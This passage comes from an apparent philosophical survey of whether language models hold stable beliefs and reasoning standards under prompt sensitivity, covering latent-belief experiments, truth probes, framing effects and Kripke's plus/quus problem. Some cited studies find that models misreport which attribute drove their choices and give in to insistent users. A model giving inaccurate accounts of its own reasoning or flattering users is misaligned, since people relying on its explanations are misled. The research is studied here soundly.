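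High concordance isn't sufficient evidence of belief, because the cases differ so much. An elderly patient with diabetes and high blood pressure should get a higher answer to every prompt than a healthy young one, and a simple formula for medical risk would also rank them correctly. Wilder writes in a blog post that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. Predicting answers to unseen framings provides stronger evidence, because it works only if the model combines its belief with the stated costs or odds roughly as a rational agent would. Even so, the researchers acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still refuse to call the number a belief.

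### A steady belief with a moving threshold

The researchers also compared the fitted thresholds of three models with the thresholds in their instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra's were the closest, while those of Qwen3 32B and especially Gemma 3 4B were further off and differed between framings that should have been equivalent. Models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another form, though this effect was largely absent in the strongest model.

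A model can therefore have a stable belief and an unstable threshold. Suppose its latent belief about a patient stays at 25%. It screens the patient when told to act at 20%, but declines the equivalent bet because its actual threshold for bets is 30%. The model has changed how much belief it requires before acting, which is the closest thing in this experiment to a standard of evidence. Someone who saw only the two decisions might wrongly conclude that its belief about the patient had changed.

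For weaker models, this only partly meets the challenge from prompt sensitivity. Their answers draw on the same belief, but the standard they apply to it depends on how the prompt describes the decision. The researchers note that declining bets could also reflect risk aversion, which isn't necessarily irrational.

The strongest models do better, since their thresholds hardly moved when only the framing changed. But 12 of the 13 decisions specified, directly or indirectly, what threshold to use, and a model that correctly applies a given threshold may have no view of its own about how much evidence is enough. The remaining decision left the threshold to the model but had only one wording in each domain, so the experiment can't show whether a model's own threshold would stay stable when the framing changes.

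The tests were also fairly undemanding. They covered only three domains, and every question had two possible answers. The prompts included no personas, and no user pressed the model to change its mind. The patient's profile or the game transcript was the same in all 16 prompts, so the experiment varied the questions about the evidence but not how the evidence was presented. Several of the largest effects in earlier experiments came from conditions of the kind these tests left out, such as a few scenes of Shakespeare before a mathematics problem or a long argument about whether the Earth is flat.

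### Different reasoning, different belief

A model's belief about a case can also change while it reasons. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without giving a probability. They then continued each passage five times, each time asking for a probability. This gave 25 reports per case, which they could group by the passage that preceded them.

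About half the variance in the reports on a case came from which passage of reasoning the model had written. The rest was among reports that followed the same passage, so the split is like the one between and within wordings. If the average reports for different passages had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and reports following the same passage also had a standard deviation of 5 points, two reports would typically differ by about 7 points if they followed the same passage and about 10 if they followed different ones. The real differences could be larger or smaller, because the total variance can't be worked out from these shares.

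In a second version, the researchers continued each passage with all 16 prompts. Answers given after one passage were better at predicting other answers after the same passage than at predicting answers after a different one, sometimes by a wide margin. But they usually predicted both to some extent, so separate runs of a model have a good deal in common. This bears on whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation.

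The prompt never changed, so the variation isn't prompt sensitivity, but it does mean that the evidence alone doesn't determine the belief. The reasoning adds no facts about the patient, yet some arguments lead the model to a higher probability than others. People who think a problem through twice may also reach different conclusions. Neither of the two models was the strongest in the study.

### Choices and the reasons given for them

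Predictable behaviour doesn't guarantee that a model can identify what its behaviour depends on. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, and name the attribute that mattered most. The drugs were rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on every attribute. They tested GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and two open models with 14 billion weights, each with and without extended reasoning.

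To find out what the choices depended on, they fitted a weight *β<sub>f</sub>* for each attribute using 400 pairs of options:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{choose A}) = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f\, d_f$$

Here *d<sub>f</sub>* is how many levels better A is than B on attribute *f*. The driver is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety and 0.4 for durability. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, while B is one level better on safety and two on durability. The totals are 1.5 for A and 1.8 for B, so the model should choose B about 57% of the time, and the driver is safety. If it chooses B and reports that durability mattered most, its stated reason doesn't match the driver.

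On 100 new pairs, the formula predicted 80.4% of choices, which is close to the best that any rule based on the attributes alone could have done. The researchers presented each pair in several versions, with the attributes in a different order or the labels A and B swapped, and sampled each version three times. Two answers about the same pair agreed only 73.3% of the time. A model that chose one option in each pair 84% of the time would give matching answers at about that rate (0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73), so no such rule could have predicted much more than 84% of choices.

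The stated reason matched the driver 61.0% of the time. This understates the accuracy of the models' self-reports, because the driver is the best reason for the *predicted* choice. When the prediction was wrong, a sensible reason for the actual choice would usually count as a mismatch. If all the matches came from correct predictions, the match rate for those predictions was about 76%. However, some matches were easy because only one attribute favoured the chosen option.

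Many of the mismatches occurred in close calls like the one between safety and durability above. When the researchers defined the driver by the actual choice, the stated reason differed from the driver in 42.0% of the closest quarter of cases and 11.0% of the clearest quarter.

They also compared the two in 314 cases where the driver differed from the attribute the model named. Deleting the driver from the prompt changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, while deleting the named attribute changed it 36.0% of the time. Still, the models weren't naming attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases.

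Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have "superficial belief", by which they mean patterns of choice stable enough to support a weak, local attribution of belief. The weights matter for reasoning standards because they describe how a model trades one consideration against another. A model may make these trade-offs fairly consistently and still be wrong about which consideration decided a case. Its descriptions of its standards, whether they vary or stay the same, therefore don't establish whether it has a stable one.

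### Readings from inside the model

Researchers can use probes to look for a model's beliefs without relying on what it says or chooses. A typical probe uses a statement's position along a single direction in the model's internal activity as a measure of how true the model takes the statement to be.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how context affects these readings in Llama 2 and OLMo, two older families of open models. They put a claim after a supporting or contradicting premise, then replaced the premise with an unrelated one or with random characters. Some sensitivity to context is desirable. For example, a model should be more confident that four children are wet after reading that they are playing in water.

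On school science questions, one probe of Llama 2 7B gave claims an average reading of 0.50 without a premise, 0.92 after a supporting premise and 0.10 after a contradicting one. But an unrelated premise or a string of random characters also moved its readings, by more than half as much as a relevant premise did. For a probe trained without premises, irrelevant text moved the readings about as much as a relevant premise.

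The readings seem to reflect something the model uses. When the researchers shifted the internal representation of a premise towards "false", the reading for the claim it supported fell by up to about 10 percentage points.

An unstable reading could still come from a flaw in the probe rather than an unstable belief in the model. In Poulis, Crovella and Terzi's *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified such statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer of Llama 3.1 8B onward. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 reversed nearly every true or false label, and the problem disappeared only in the middle layers. The earlier probes had apparently picked up a feature of the sentence's form. Telling the model to assess whether a statement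 was correct also changed the direction the probe found.

Probes may also detect what a user expects to hear. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on one kind of truth worked on four others but did poorly when the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, which made a false statement the expected one.

### When a conversation reverses the reading

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger shifts in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on simple factual questions, including some asked after the model had agreed to give the opposite of the correct answer to every question. This was meant to stop the probe from merely detecting which answer the model was about to give.

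They then fed the model a conversation about whether it was conscious. At the start, the probe rated "No" as the more factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). By the end, it rated "Yes" as more factual. The readings also reversed in a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, where the facts are less open to dispute. Readings for unrelated questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same.

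Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and had not changed its beliefs. When they had it take both sides of a debate about its own consciousness, the readings shifted back and forth with each speaker. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had little effect. The shifts were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and slight in the 4-billion one, so the larger models were less stable on this measure.

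The result is hard to reconcile with the historical role-play that Sturgeon and colleagues studied, where an instruction to play Darwin changed what Llama 3.3 70B said but barely changed the probe's reading. The probe did register a much larger change (0.28 on the scale from false to true) in a version of the model that training had made generally malicious, so it wasn't simply insensitive. It also doesn't seem to matter that they read each statement from the user's side of the conversation, since reading it from the model's side gave similar results.

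The results may differ because Gemma's conversations included answers, attributed to the model, that already took a position on the topic, while a prompt that only assigns a role does not. If so, a model's internal readings are fairly stable when it is assigned a role, but much less stable once the conversation has it arguing for a claim. This is only a guess, since the studies also used different models and topics.

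### Beliefs alongside other claims

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) introduced P-StaT in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* to test whether a model's beliefs survive exposure to irrelevant claims. They applied it to 16 open models, using true statements about cities, drugs and word meanings, and two kinds of statement that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some were about invented things ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates") and others about familiar fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean").

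In one version of the test, they retrained a probe with the invented or fictional statements labelled as true. In the other, they put 100 such statements in the prompt before asking the model about a real one. The table shows what share of the true statements initially classified as true lost that classification. I calculated these shares from the published counts.

| Statements about | Probe, invented | Probe, fictional | Prompt, invented | Prompt, fictional |
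|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.3% | 0.4% | 59% | 43% |
| Drugs | 5.8% | 0.8% | 66% | 60% |
| Word meanings | 47% | 5.9% | 53% | 45% |

The highest figures, as a share of all true statements, are 32.7% for the probe and 36.3% for the prompt. In every row, invented statements were more destabilising than fictional ones. The researchers conclude that unfamiliar content destabilises a model's beliefs more than familiar fiction does.

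The probe results don't really support a claim about beliefs, because retraining a probe changes the measuring instrument, not the model. They show that made-up word meanings look much like true ones in the model's internal activity, so a probe that has to accept the made-up meanings will misclassify many of the true ones. The prompt results do concern the model's behaviour, and the effect is dramatic. But there was no comparison with 100 harmless statements, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the content of the statements added to the prompt. Even without those additions, the models called only 61% of the true statements about cities true, which suggests that many models had trouble with the task itself.

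A follow-up by three researchers, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, leaves the probe alone and asks how well each belief holds up beside the model's others. It defines the stability of a belief *P* as

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of other claims } x \text{ for which } P(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of other claims } x}$$

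The other claims are all those in the same domain that the model doesn't reject, and *t* is the lowest probability among the statements it believes. To estimate the conditional probability, the researchers probed sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*". If the probability that Oslo is in Norway stays above *t* given 88 of 100 other claims, the stability of that belief is 0.88. Across 12 models, the typical average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for word meanings. A second method of estimation gave scores much closer to 1, so the ranking of beliefs is more informative than the scores.

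Belief strength explained less than half of the variation in stability. The researchers also paired beliefs of similar strength and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and domain, though the differences were small (a median of 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on the domain) and most were statistically uncertain. Stability did not consistently vary with model size. By contrast, Smolin and Wilder found that coherence across questions improved with capability, so a model might become more consistent in its answers about one case without its beliefs becoming more resistant to the rest of the prompt. However, the 12 models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and size is only a rough guide to capability.

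The most favourable evidence from probes comes from *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026), whose title refers to attention heads. The paper applies four criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) for deciding whether an internal representation counts as belief-like. Large models did well on accuracy (the representation separates truths from falsehoods) and on use (changing it reliably changes behaviour). They also met the uniformity criterion (the same direction works across topics) when the probe's training data were diverse.

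The fourth criterion is coherence, or whether the beliefs fit together, and the results for it were only moderate. This criterion matters most for reasoning standards because rules of inference govern how one belief should bear on another. A model could represent many truths accurately and act on them, yet still draw different conclusions from them because of an irrelevant sentence.

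## Whether a system this variable can have standards at all

The challenge from prompt sensitivity assumes that having a reasoning standard requires a stable disposition to follow it, but nobody's dispositions are perfectly stable. A claims clerk might accept a GPS unit as an accessory on Monday morning and refuse a similar one late on Friday, and we wouldn't conclude that she had no standard for accessories. How much variation is too much depends on what it takes to have beliefs and standards, and philosophers disagree about that.

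### Matching a profile

According to dispositional theories, to believe something is to be disposed to behave, think and feel in certain ways. In an example from Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so when asked, go to the fridge when they want a beer, infer that there is beer in the house, and be surprised if they find none. Schwitzgebel calls this cluster of tendencies a dispositional stereotype and thinks that having the belief is nothing more than matching the stereotype well enough. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, though some matter more than others.

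We can describe a reasoning standard in the same way. A model with a standard for car accessories should accept a roof rack and reject a bag of shopping, regardless of how the question ends. It should infer that a policy covering accessories covers the rack, and detect when two of its verdicts conflict. Some parts of a stereotype, such as feeling surprise, involve conscious experience, which models may not have. We can set those parts aside and ask how well a model matches the rest.

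This theory allows quite a lot of variation because it excuses some departures from the stereotype. Suppose Joe knows there is beer in his fridge but tells a guest there isn't because he doesn't want to share. His denial doesn't count against his belief, since he'll behave as expected once the guest has left. If he denied it sincerely, we'd expect him to depart from the stereotype in many other ways too. Schwitzgebel suggests we decide whether to excuse a departure by considering how wide a range of circumstances it affects and how much they matter. He doubts that anyone could turn this into an explicit rule.

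Some prompt sensitivity is easy to excuse on these grounds. If reordering the options changes a model's answer only when two options are nearly tied, its behaviour on clearer questions still fits the stereotype. Rodionov and colleagues found that models checked their work less when scenes from Shakespeare came before a problem. This is harder to excuse, because the effect appeared in both mathematics and science, and long prompts full of irrelevant text are common in ordinary use.

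Some cases fall between a full match and no match, and Schwitzgebel calls these in-between cases of belief. His paper *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if their own were superior. He thinks it isn't quite right to say either that they believe in equality or that they don't.

Some models may be in a similar position. A model that always says "yes" to two wordings of the same question and "no" to two others partly matches the stereotypes for two opposite beliefs. It isn't merely unsure, since it shows no sign of doubt under any wording.

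A model's outward behaviour may not show why it changes its answers. Moore (2023) explains in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that Schwitzgebel calls his account "superficial" because it identifies belief with a surface pattern, whereas "deep" accounts identify it with whatever causes the pattern. Two models could give the same changing answers, one because it misreads negated questions and the other because it has no settled view of accessories. Under a dispositional theory, we can distinguish them only by finding another situation in which they would behave differently.

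### The best explanation of behaviour

The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended interpretationism, the view behind the latent-belief experiments. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, this view requires us to attribute beliefs and desires together. If a model says that Steve isn't covered, it might believe this and want to be accurate, or it might believe that he is covered and want to please the insurer. We need a wider pattern of behaviour to decide between these explanations. If trivial changes to the prompt disrupt that pattern, it is hard to see the model as pursuing any goal. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

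One possible reply to the objection that a model is too variable to have standards is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model only seems unstable, because it has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

The second reply could explain why models give in to insistent users. It doesn't explain why Phi-3-mini, when asked what kind of energy a radiator gives off, chose whichever answer was listed first, since no user would be more pleased by "solar" than by "heat". A goal invented to cover every case would be little more than a list of what the model does.

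Models do show more purpose in longer tasks. Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents, which break a job into steps, edit several files, run tests and change their plans when something fails. A natural explanation is that the agent has beliefs about the code and wants to finish the job. They also see complications, such as the user setting the goal and each session normally starting without memory of the last. Still, an agent could hardly finish a long job if its view of the code changed with every rewording of an error message.

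Interpretationists disagree about how much inconsistency they can allow. For Dennett, attributing a belief to a system is justified if it helps us predict what the system will do. Suppose that under two wordings of a case, a model always says that Steve is covered, and under two others it always says that he isn't. A single belief about the GPS unit would predict only half of these verdicts, while the wording would predict all of them, so the belief explains nothing. If the model said that Steve was covered in response to 19 of 20 wordings, a single belief would predict 95% of its verdicts. The strongest models in the latent-belief experiments were closer to the second case, although those experiments varied the question asked about each case more than its wording.

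Davidson held the stricter view that we can't interpret a subject as having beliefs at all unless those beliefs are largely true and fit together. A system too erratic to have reasoning standards would then have no beliefs either. So a critic who accepts this view and says that language models have no reasoning standards must also say that they believe nothing, which is a much bolder claim.

### Quasi-beliefs

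In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes models as having "quasi-beliefs", which lets him discuss what they believe without settling whether they really believe anything. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief. For example, if a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux, we can predict which commands it will use. Congdon (2025) points out in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that interpretationists define belief in exactly this way, whereas Chalmers offers the definition only for a new term.

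Instability is still a problem for this weaker notion of belief, because a system might be too erratic to interpret as having even quasi-beliefs. Chalmers replies that interpretation doesn't require complete consistency. He thinks current models have a consistent enough core to support many quasi-beliefs, though they will lack them in domains where their behaviour is too inconsistent.

One objection to "quasi-" is that it encourages us to treat an attribution as roughly true in every context, when it may be entirely true in some and false in others. An insurer who is told that a model quasi-believes GPS units are accessories will expect it to approve them on every form. If the model approves them only when the form ends "yes or no", knowing that would be more useful to the insurer than the general label.

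The objection is too strong if it rules out every attribution that has exceptions. We call people patient even if they sometimes lose their temper. But the objection exposes a weakness in Chalmers's reply, which allows for inconsistency in particular domains. Prompt sensitivity isn't confined to particular domains, because a question on any subject can be reworded. To find the consistent core, we need to know both which topics a model is reliable on and how far its verdicts on those topics stay the same when the questions are reworded.

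### A state inside the system

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. This view makes variable answers easier to accept, because a person with a steady belief can still say different things. What they say also depends on what they want and how they understand the question. Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists will find it easier to decide whether models have beliefs, since researchers can inspect all of a model's internal activity. But they also question whether a representation can count as a belief if it doesn't guide behaviour consistently across prompts.

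The four criteria discussed earlier, which Herrmann and Levinstein propose in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make the question more precise. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | How prompt sensitivity threatens it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Being mostly right about settled matters | Only slightly, since errors under different wordings often cancel out |
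| Coherence | Beliefs that fit together and survive rewording | Directly |
| Uniformity | One way of representing truth across subjects | If the form of a sentence changes how the model represents truth |
| Use | A role in deciding the output | If the wording determines whether the representation plays that role |

Coherence is the criterion most at risk. Herrmann and Levinstein require a model to have the same belief about "the cup is to the right of the dog" as about "the dog is to the left of the cup". Otherwise, they say, it's unclear what the model believes. They also require the method for identifying beliefs to work for combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

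Earlier methods of reading beliefs did badly on this criterion. In one test that the pair describe, a probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences. Coherence alone doesn't show that a probe is reading beliefs, though, because other properties of sentences can also be coherent. For example, a probe could detect what most Westerners believe and give perfectly coherent readings.

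Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. If a model represented truth differently for each subject, it would still have beliefs in a sense, but researchers would struggle to find them. A better method of measurement could solve that problem, but it couldn't help if the model's beliefs really did change when a question was reworded.

A model that met all four criteria might still lack a reasoning standard. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its evidence, but chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains success. That's sensible for finding beliefs, but a reasoning standard governs how beliefs should follow from evidence. A model could store thousands of truths and still have no consistent way of deciding whether a new claim is credible. To find out whether it had one, we'd have to give it new evidence and see what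 it concluded.

### When models ought to be coherent

These criteria concern what a system needs in order to have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues also consider whether a model that breaks the rules of coherence is doing anything wrong. They think it is, provided that its training has given its internal states the function of being true.

They argue for this partly with a result that the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998. The result uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between a set of credences and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose a model's credence that Steve is covered is 0.6 and its credence that he isn't is 0.5. These add up to 1.1, but they should add up to 1. The table compares them with a pair that adds up to 1.

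| Credences (covered, not covered) | Score if Steve is covered | Score if he isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.410 | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.610 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

Joyce proved that for any credences that break the rules of probability, there are others that are closer to the truth whatever the facts are. A person or machine that aims at truth therefore has a reason to avoid credences that break those rules.

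Hofweber and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to how beliefs change over time. They think Bayes' rule doesn't yet apply to language models because it's unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. If they are right, the standards for revising beliefs, which are the most relevant here, don't yet apply to models. But they accept that people get evidence from what others tell them, and a mechanic's report in a prompt seems to be evidence of the same kind.

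The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state isn't a belief unless it can change in response to strong contrary evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein, who discuss her argument, argue that a model with fixed weights can still meet this condition because it learns from what is in the prompt. If Helton is right, beliefs require some sensitivity to context. A model that gave the same verdict on Steve's claim whatever the mechanic found would be stable, but it wouldn't be applying a standard of evidence.

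Incoherent answers don't always show that a model is ignoring a norm. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a contradictory answer may faithfully reflect the model's contradictory training text. They suggest distinguishing this from a failure of rationality by training models on text whose consistency researchers can control.

### People change their answers too

Changes in wording also make people inconsistent. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group was told that the first option would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group was told that 400 people would die under the first option, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance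 that all 600 would. The two versions describe the same outcomes, but 72% chose the certain option in the first version and only 22% in the second.

This is a framing effect, a change in judgment or choice caused by describing the same problem in a different but equivalent way. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the people would have chosen differently if given the other version (72% minus 22%). By comparison, when Yun and colleagues asked models about medical treatments, rewording added only about 4 percentage points to the disagreement that occurred by chance. The comparison is loose because the tasks are so different and the disease problem concerns a choice rather than a belief. Some readers may also take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200.

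People make similar mistakes about facts. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. People often answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's, and early or small language models often did the same.

Models have a similar problem with an old riddle. A boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. Models correctly reply that the surgeon is his mother, but some have given the same reply even in a version where the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that in both cases, a familiar question triggers a learned answer too quickly.

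The human examples show that a reasoner can have standards and still respond to irrelevant wording. They don't show that language models have standards, because similar mistakes can have different causes. For people, we have other evidence of standards. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that people who saw their conflicting answers were usually puzzled, and that they wanted to be consistent but still felt drawn to both choices. This suggests that they accepted a standard and had trouble following it. An experimenter could show a model its own conflicting verdicts, but an apology from a model that has learned to be agreeable would be weak evidence that it accepts a standard.

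### Competence and slips

If people can have standards without always following them, we need a way to tell a lapse from the absence of a standard. The usual way is to distinguish competence from performance. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction to explain how someone can know a language's grammar and still speak ungrammatically when tired or distracted.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen applied the distinction between competence and performance to reasoning in 1981, partly in response to Tversky and Kahneman's work. He argued that experiments can't show ordinary adults to be incompetent reasoners, because theories of good reasoning ultimately rest on ordinary people's considered intuitions and so describe what people are competent to do. In his view, when people reason badly in an experiment, either they have failed to apply their competence or the experimenter has misunderstood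 the task.

Cohen's argument is controversial even when applied to people, and it doesn't transfer to language models, because nobody tests a theory of evidence by checking whether it agrees with a model's intuitions. The claim that a model is competent therefore needs independent support.

Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor should doubt that the student understands arithmetic, because cheating or memorised answers would explain the results better. By the same reasoning, a model's failure counts against a capacity only if lacking that capacity is the best explanation for it. For instance, models have struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, which explains the failure better than an inability to count does.

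The distinction is easier to draw for "strawberry" than for Steve's GPS unit because we know that the word contains three r's, while there is no agreed answer about the GPS unit. A defender might say that "yes" expresses the model's standard and "no" is a slip, but a critic could just as easily say the opposite. Calling either answer a slip assumes that we already know the standard.

A defender can avoid this circle by saying what is interfering with the model before looking at its verdicts. Suppose the defender thinks that models misread negated questions when they have to reply in one word. They can test this by letting the model reason before it answers under all four wordings. If the verdicts still split two against two, the explanation has failed. If all four now agree, the model probably had a single standard that its one-word answers obscured. The model would also have to reject things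 that aren't accessories, because a model that always said "yes" would agree with itself too.

Some of the earlier results pass a test like this. Nguyen and Salim's diagnosis, that models were checking facts, correctly predicted the results for "seriously doubt". Filbry and colleagues' protein problems also suggest that some models had a sound rule but needed room to apply it. But the explanation that irrelevant text merely makes a model lazy fails the test, because asking for maximum effort should then have solved the problem in Rodionov and colleagues' experiments, and it didn't.

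### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein raises a more basic problem. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

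On that interpretation, you should have said 5. Every sum you have done fits both functions, so your past answers can't show which one you meant. The same problem arose with the model that answered twenty questions about accessories, all ending "yes or no?".

Kripke argues that your having been disposed to say 125 all along doesn't settle which rule you were following, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will say that 68 + 57 is 115. If their dispositions determine which rule they follow, they are correctly following some other rule and have made no mistake. To say that they mean addition and get it wrong, we have to set aside their disposition to err, but we can't identify the errors until we know which rule they mean. A defender of language models faces the same circularity when classifying some of a model's answers as slips.

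Like Boghossian's objections, this doesn't refute the first premise of the challenge, because it shows at most that dispositions aren't sufficient to determine a rule. The sceptic's argument applies to people as well as models, so it can't show that people have standards but models don't.

In October 2026, Barman, Naim and Asher applied the problem to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They trained small models on addition and tested them on numbers longer than any in the training examples. The table shows how often the models got the whole answer right.

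| Model | Longest numbers in training | Within that length | 1 or 2 digits longer | 3 or 4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie 7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Random errors can't explain these results. If Llama had learned to add and made occasional errors at a constant rate per digit, one or two extra digits would have lowered its accuracy by only a few percentage points. Whatever it had learned matched addition only for numbers up to a certain size, as quus does.

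But that doesn't mean it had learned a different rule. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't fully separate applying the procedure from representing longer numbers. When they gave Qwen3 0.6B extra information about which column each digit was in, its accuracy rose to 72.9% on numbers one or two digits longer and 34.2% on those three or four digits longer. This information didn't include anything about carrying, so part of the problem must have been keeping track of the columns.

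They also gave larger models an explicit procedure for adding digit by digit and asked them to write down each step. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, Qwen3 32B's accuracy fell from 90% to 39%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 82% to 0%.

Adding 35 digits takes seven times as many steps as adding 5. At a constant rate of slips per step, a model that gets everything right 90% of the time at 5 digits would do so about 48% of the time at 35 (0.9<sup>7</sup>). Qwen's 39% isn't far below that, and with only 100 problems at each length, the difference could be chance. The same calculation gives 25% for Llama, so a constant rate of slips doesn't explain its fall to 0%.

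Qwen's results are therefore roughly what we'd expect from someone who follows one rule and sometimes makes mistakes. But Qwen recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums. Barman and colleagues conclude that right answers don't show that a model applied the rule. That is true of the procedure they prescribed, but Qwen may have used another method, and that would still be adding, as it is when a child gets the right sum without using the textbook's method.

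In another test, the same model wrote a general formula for each word problem and then applied it to new numbers. Its formula was correct for 191 of 214 problems. It got 181 of those 191 right with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the researchers widened the range. In these failures the model had written the correct rule but got the arithmetic wrong, which is a clear case of competence without performance. None of these models is among today's strongest, and the researchers note that tools could extend their range.

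With addition, we know the right answers and can calculate how often slips should occur. We can't calculate this for accessories, but we can look for a pattern in the changes. If a model's odd verdicts are scattered across wordings and mostly involve borderline objects, they look like slips. If they depend on how the question ends, even for clear examples such as a roof rack, the model is behaving as if the ending were part of its rule. More verdicts that fit this pattern would make that interpretation more likely, whereas a few scattered errors would matter less as the evidence grew.

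Kripke's own solution was that we count someone as adding because their answers hold up in a community that checks and corrects them. Barman and colleagues think this helps people more than models, because a model under test is checked only against a fixed set of past judgments. That is true of a model on a benchmark but less true of one in use, since users object to its mistakes and developers train later versions to avoid them. This correction gives us a standard for judging the model, but the model has that standard itself only if the correction also changes how it answers when the question is worded differently.

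## Standards that hold only relative to a context

A claims clerk may pay for a broken GPS unit after seeing only a receipt but ask for a police report before paying for a stolen car. She still has a standard of evidence, but it depends on the kind of claim. A language model whose verdicts vary with context may likewise have a different standard for each kind of context.

### One threshold or a table of them

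A context-indexed standard is one that we attribute to a system only relative to a kind of context. The simplest example is a threshold for accepting claims. A model with a single threshold *t* accepts a claim when its credence is at least *t*. The proposal replaces *t* with a function *t*(*c*), which gives a threshold for each kind of context *c*. We could index other things in the same way, such as the weight a model gives to new evidence.

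Suppose an insurer uses two models to decide which claims an investigator should check for fraud. Missing a fraudulent claim costs *r* times as much as checking an honest one, and *r* depends on the kind of claim. An experimenter measures how high a probability of fraud each model must assign to a claim before it orders a check.

| Kind of claim | *r* | Model A's threshold | Model B's threshold |
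|---|---|---|---|
| Scratched paint | 2 | 33% | 10% |
| Broken accessory | 4 | 20% | 33% |
| Stolen car | 9 | 10% | 5% |
| Injury | 19 | 5% | 20% |

Both columns define a function *t*(*c*), but only Model A's thresholds follow a sensible rule. As with the decision whether to screen a patient, the costs fix a cut-off, and ordering a check is better on average when the probability of fraud, *p*, is above it:

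$$p > \frac{1}{r+1}$$

For a fifth kind of claim, such as fire damage with an *r* of 14, this rule predicts a threshold of 6.7%, which the experimenter can test.

Model B has the same four thresholds in a different order. A cubic curve fits them exactly, as one would fit any four numbers, but it predicts a meaningless threshold of −42% when *r* is 14. The experimenter can only measure the fifth threshold and add it to the list.

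The values of *r* in the table come from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. In its harder test, which also required predictions about new kinds of decisions, the strongest models behaved much more like Model A than Model B.

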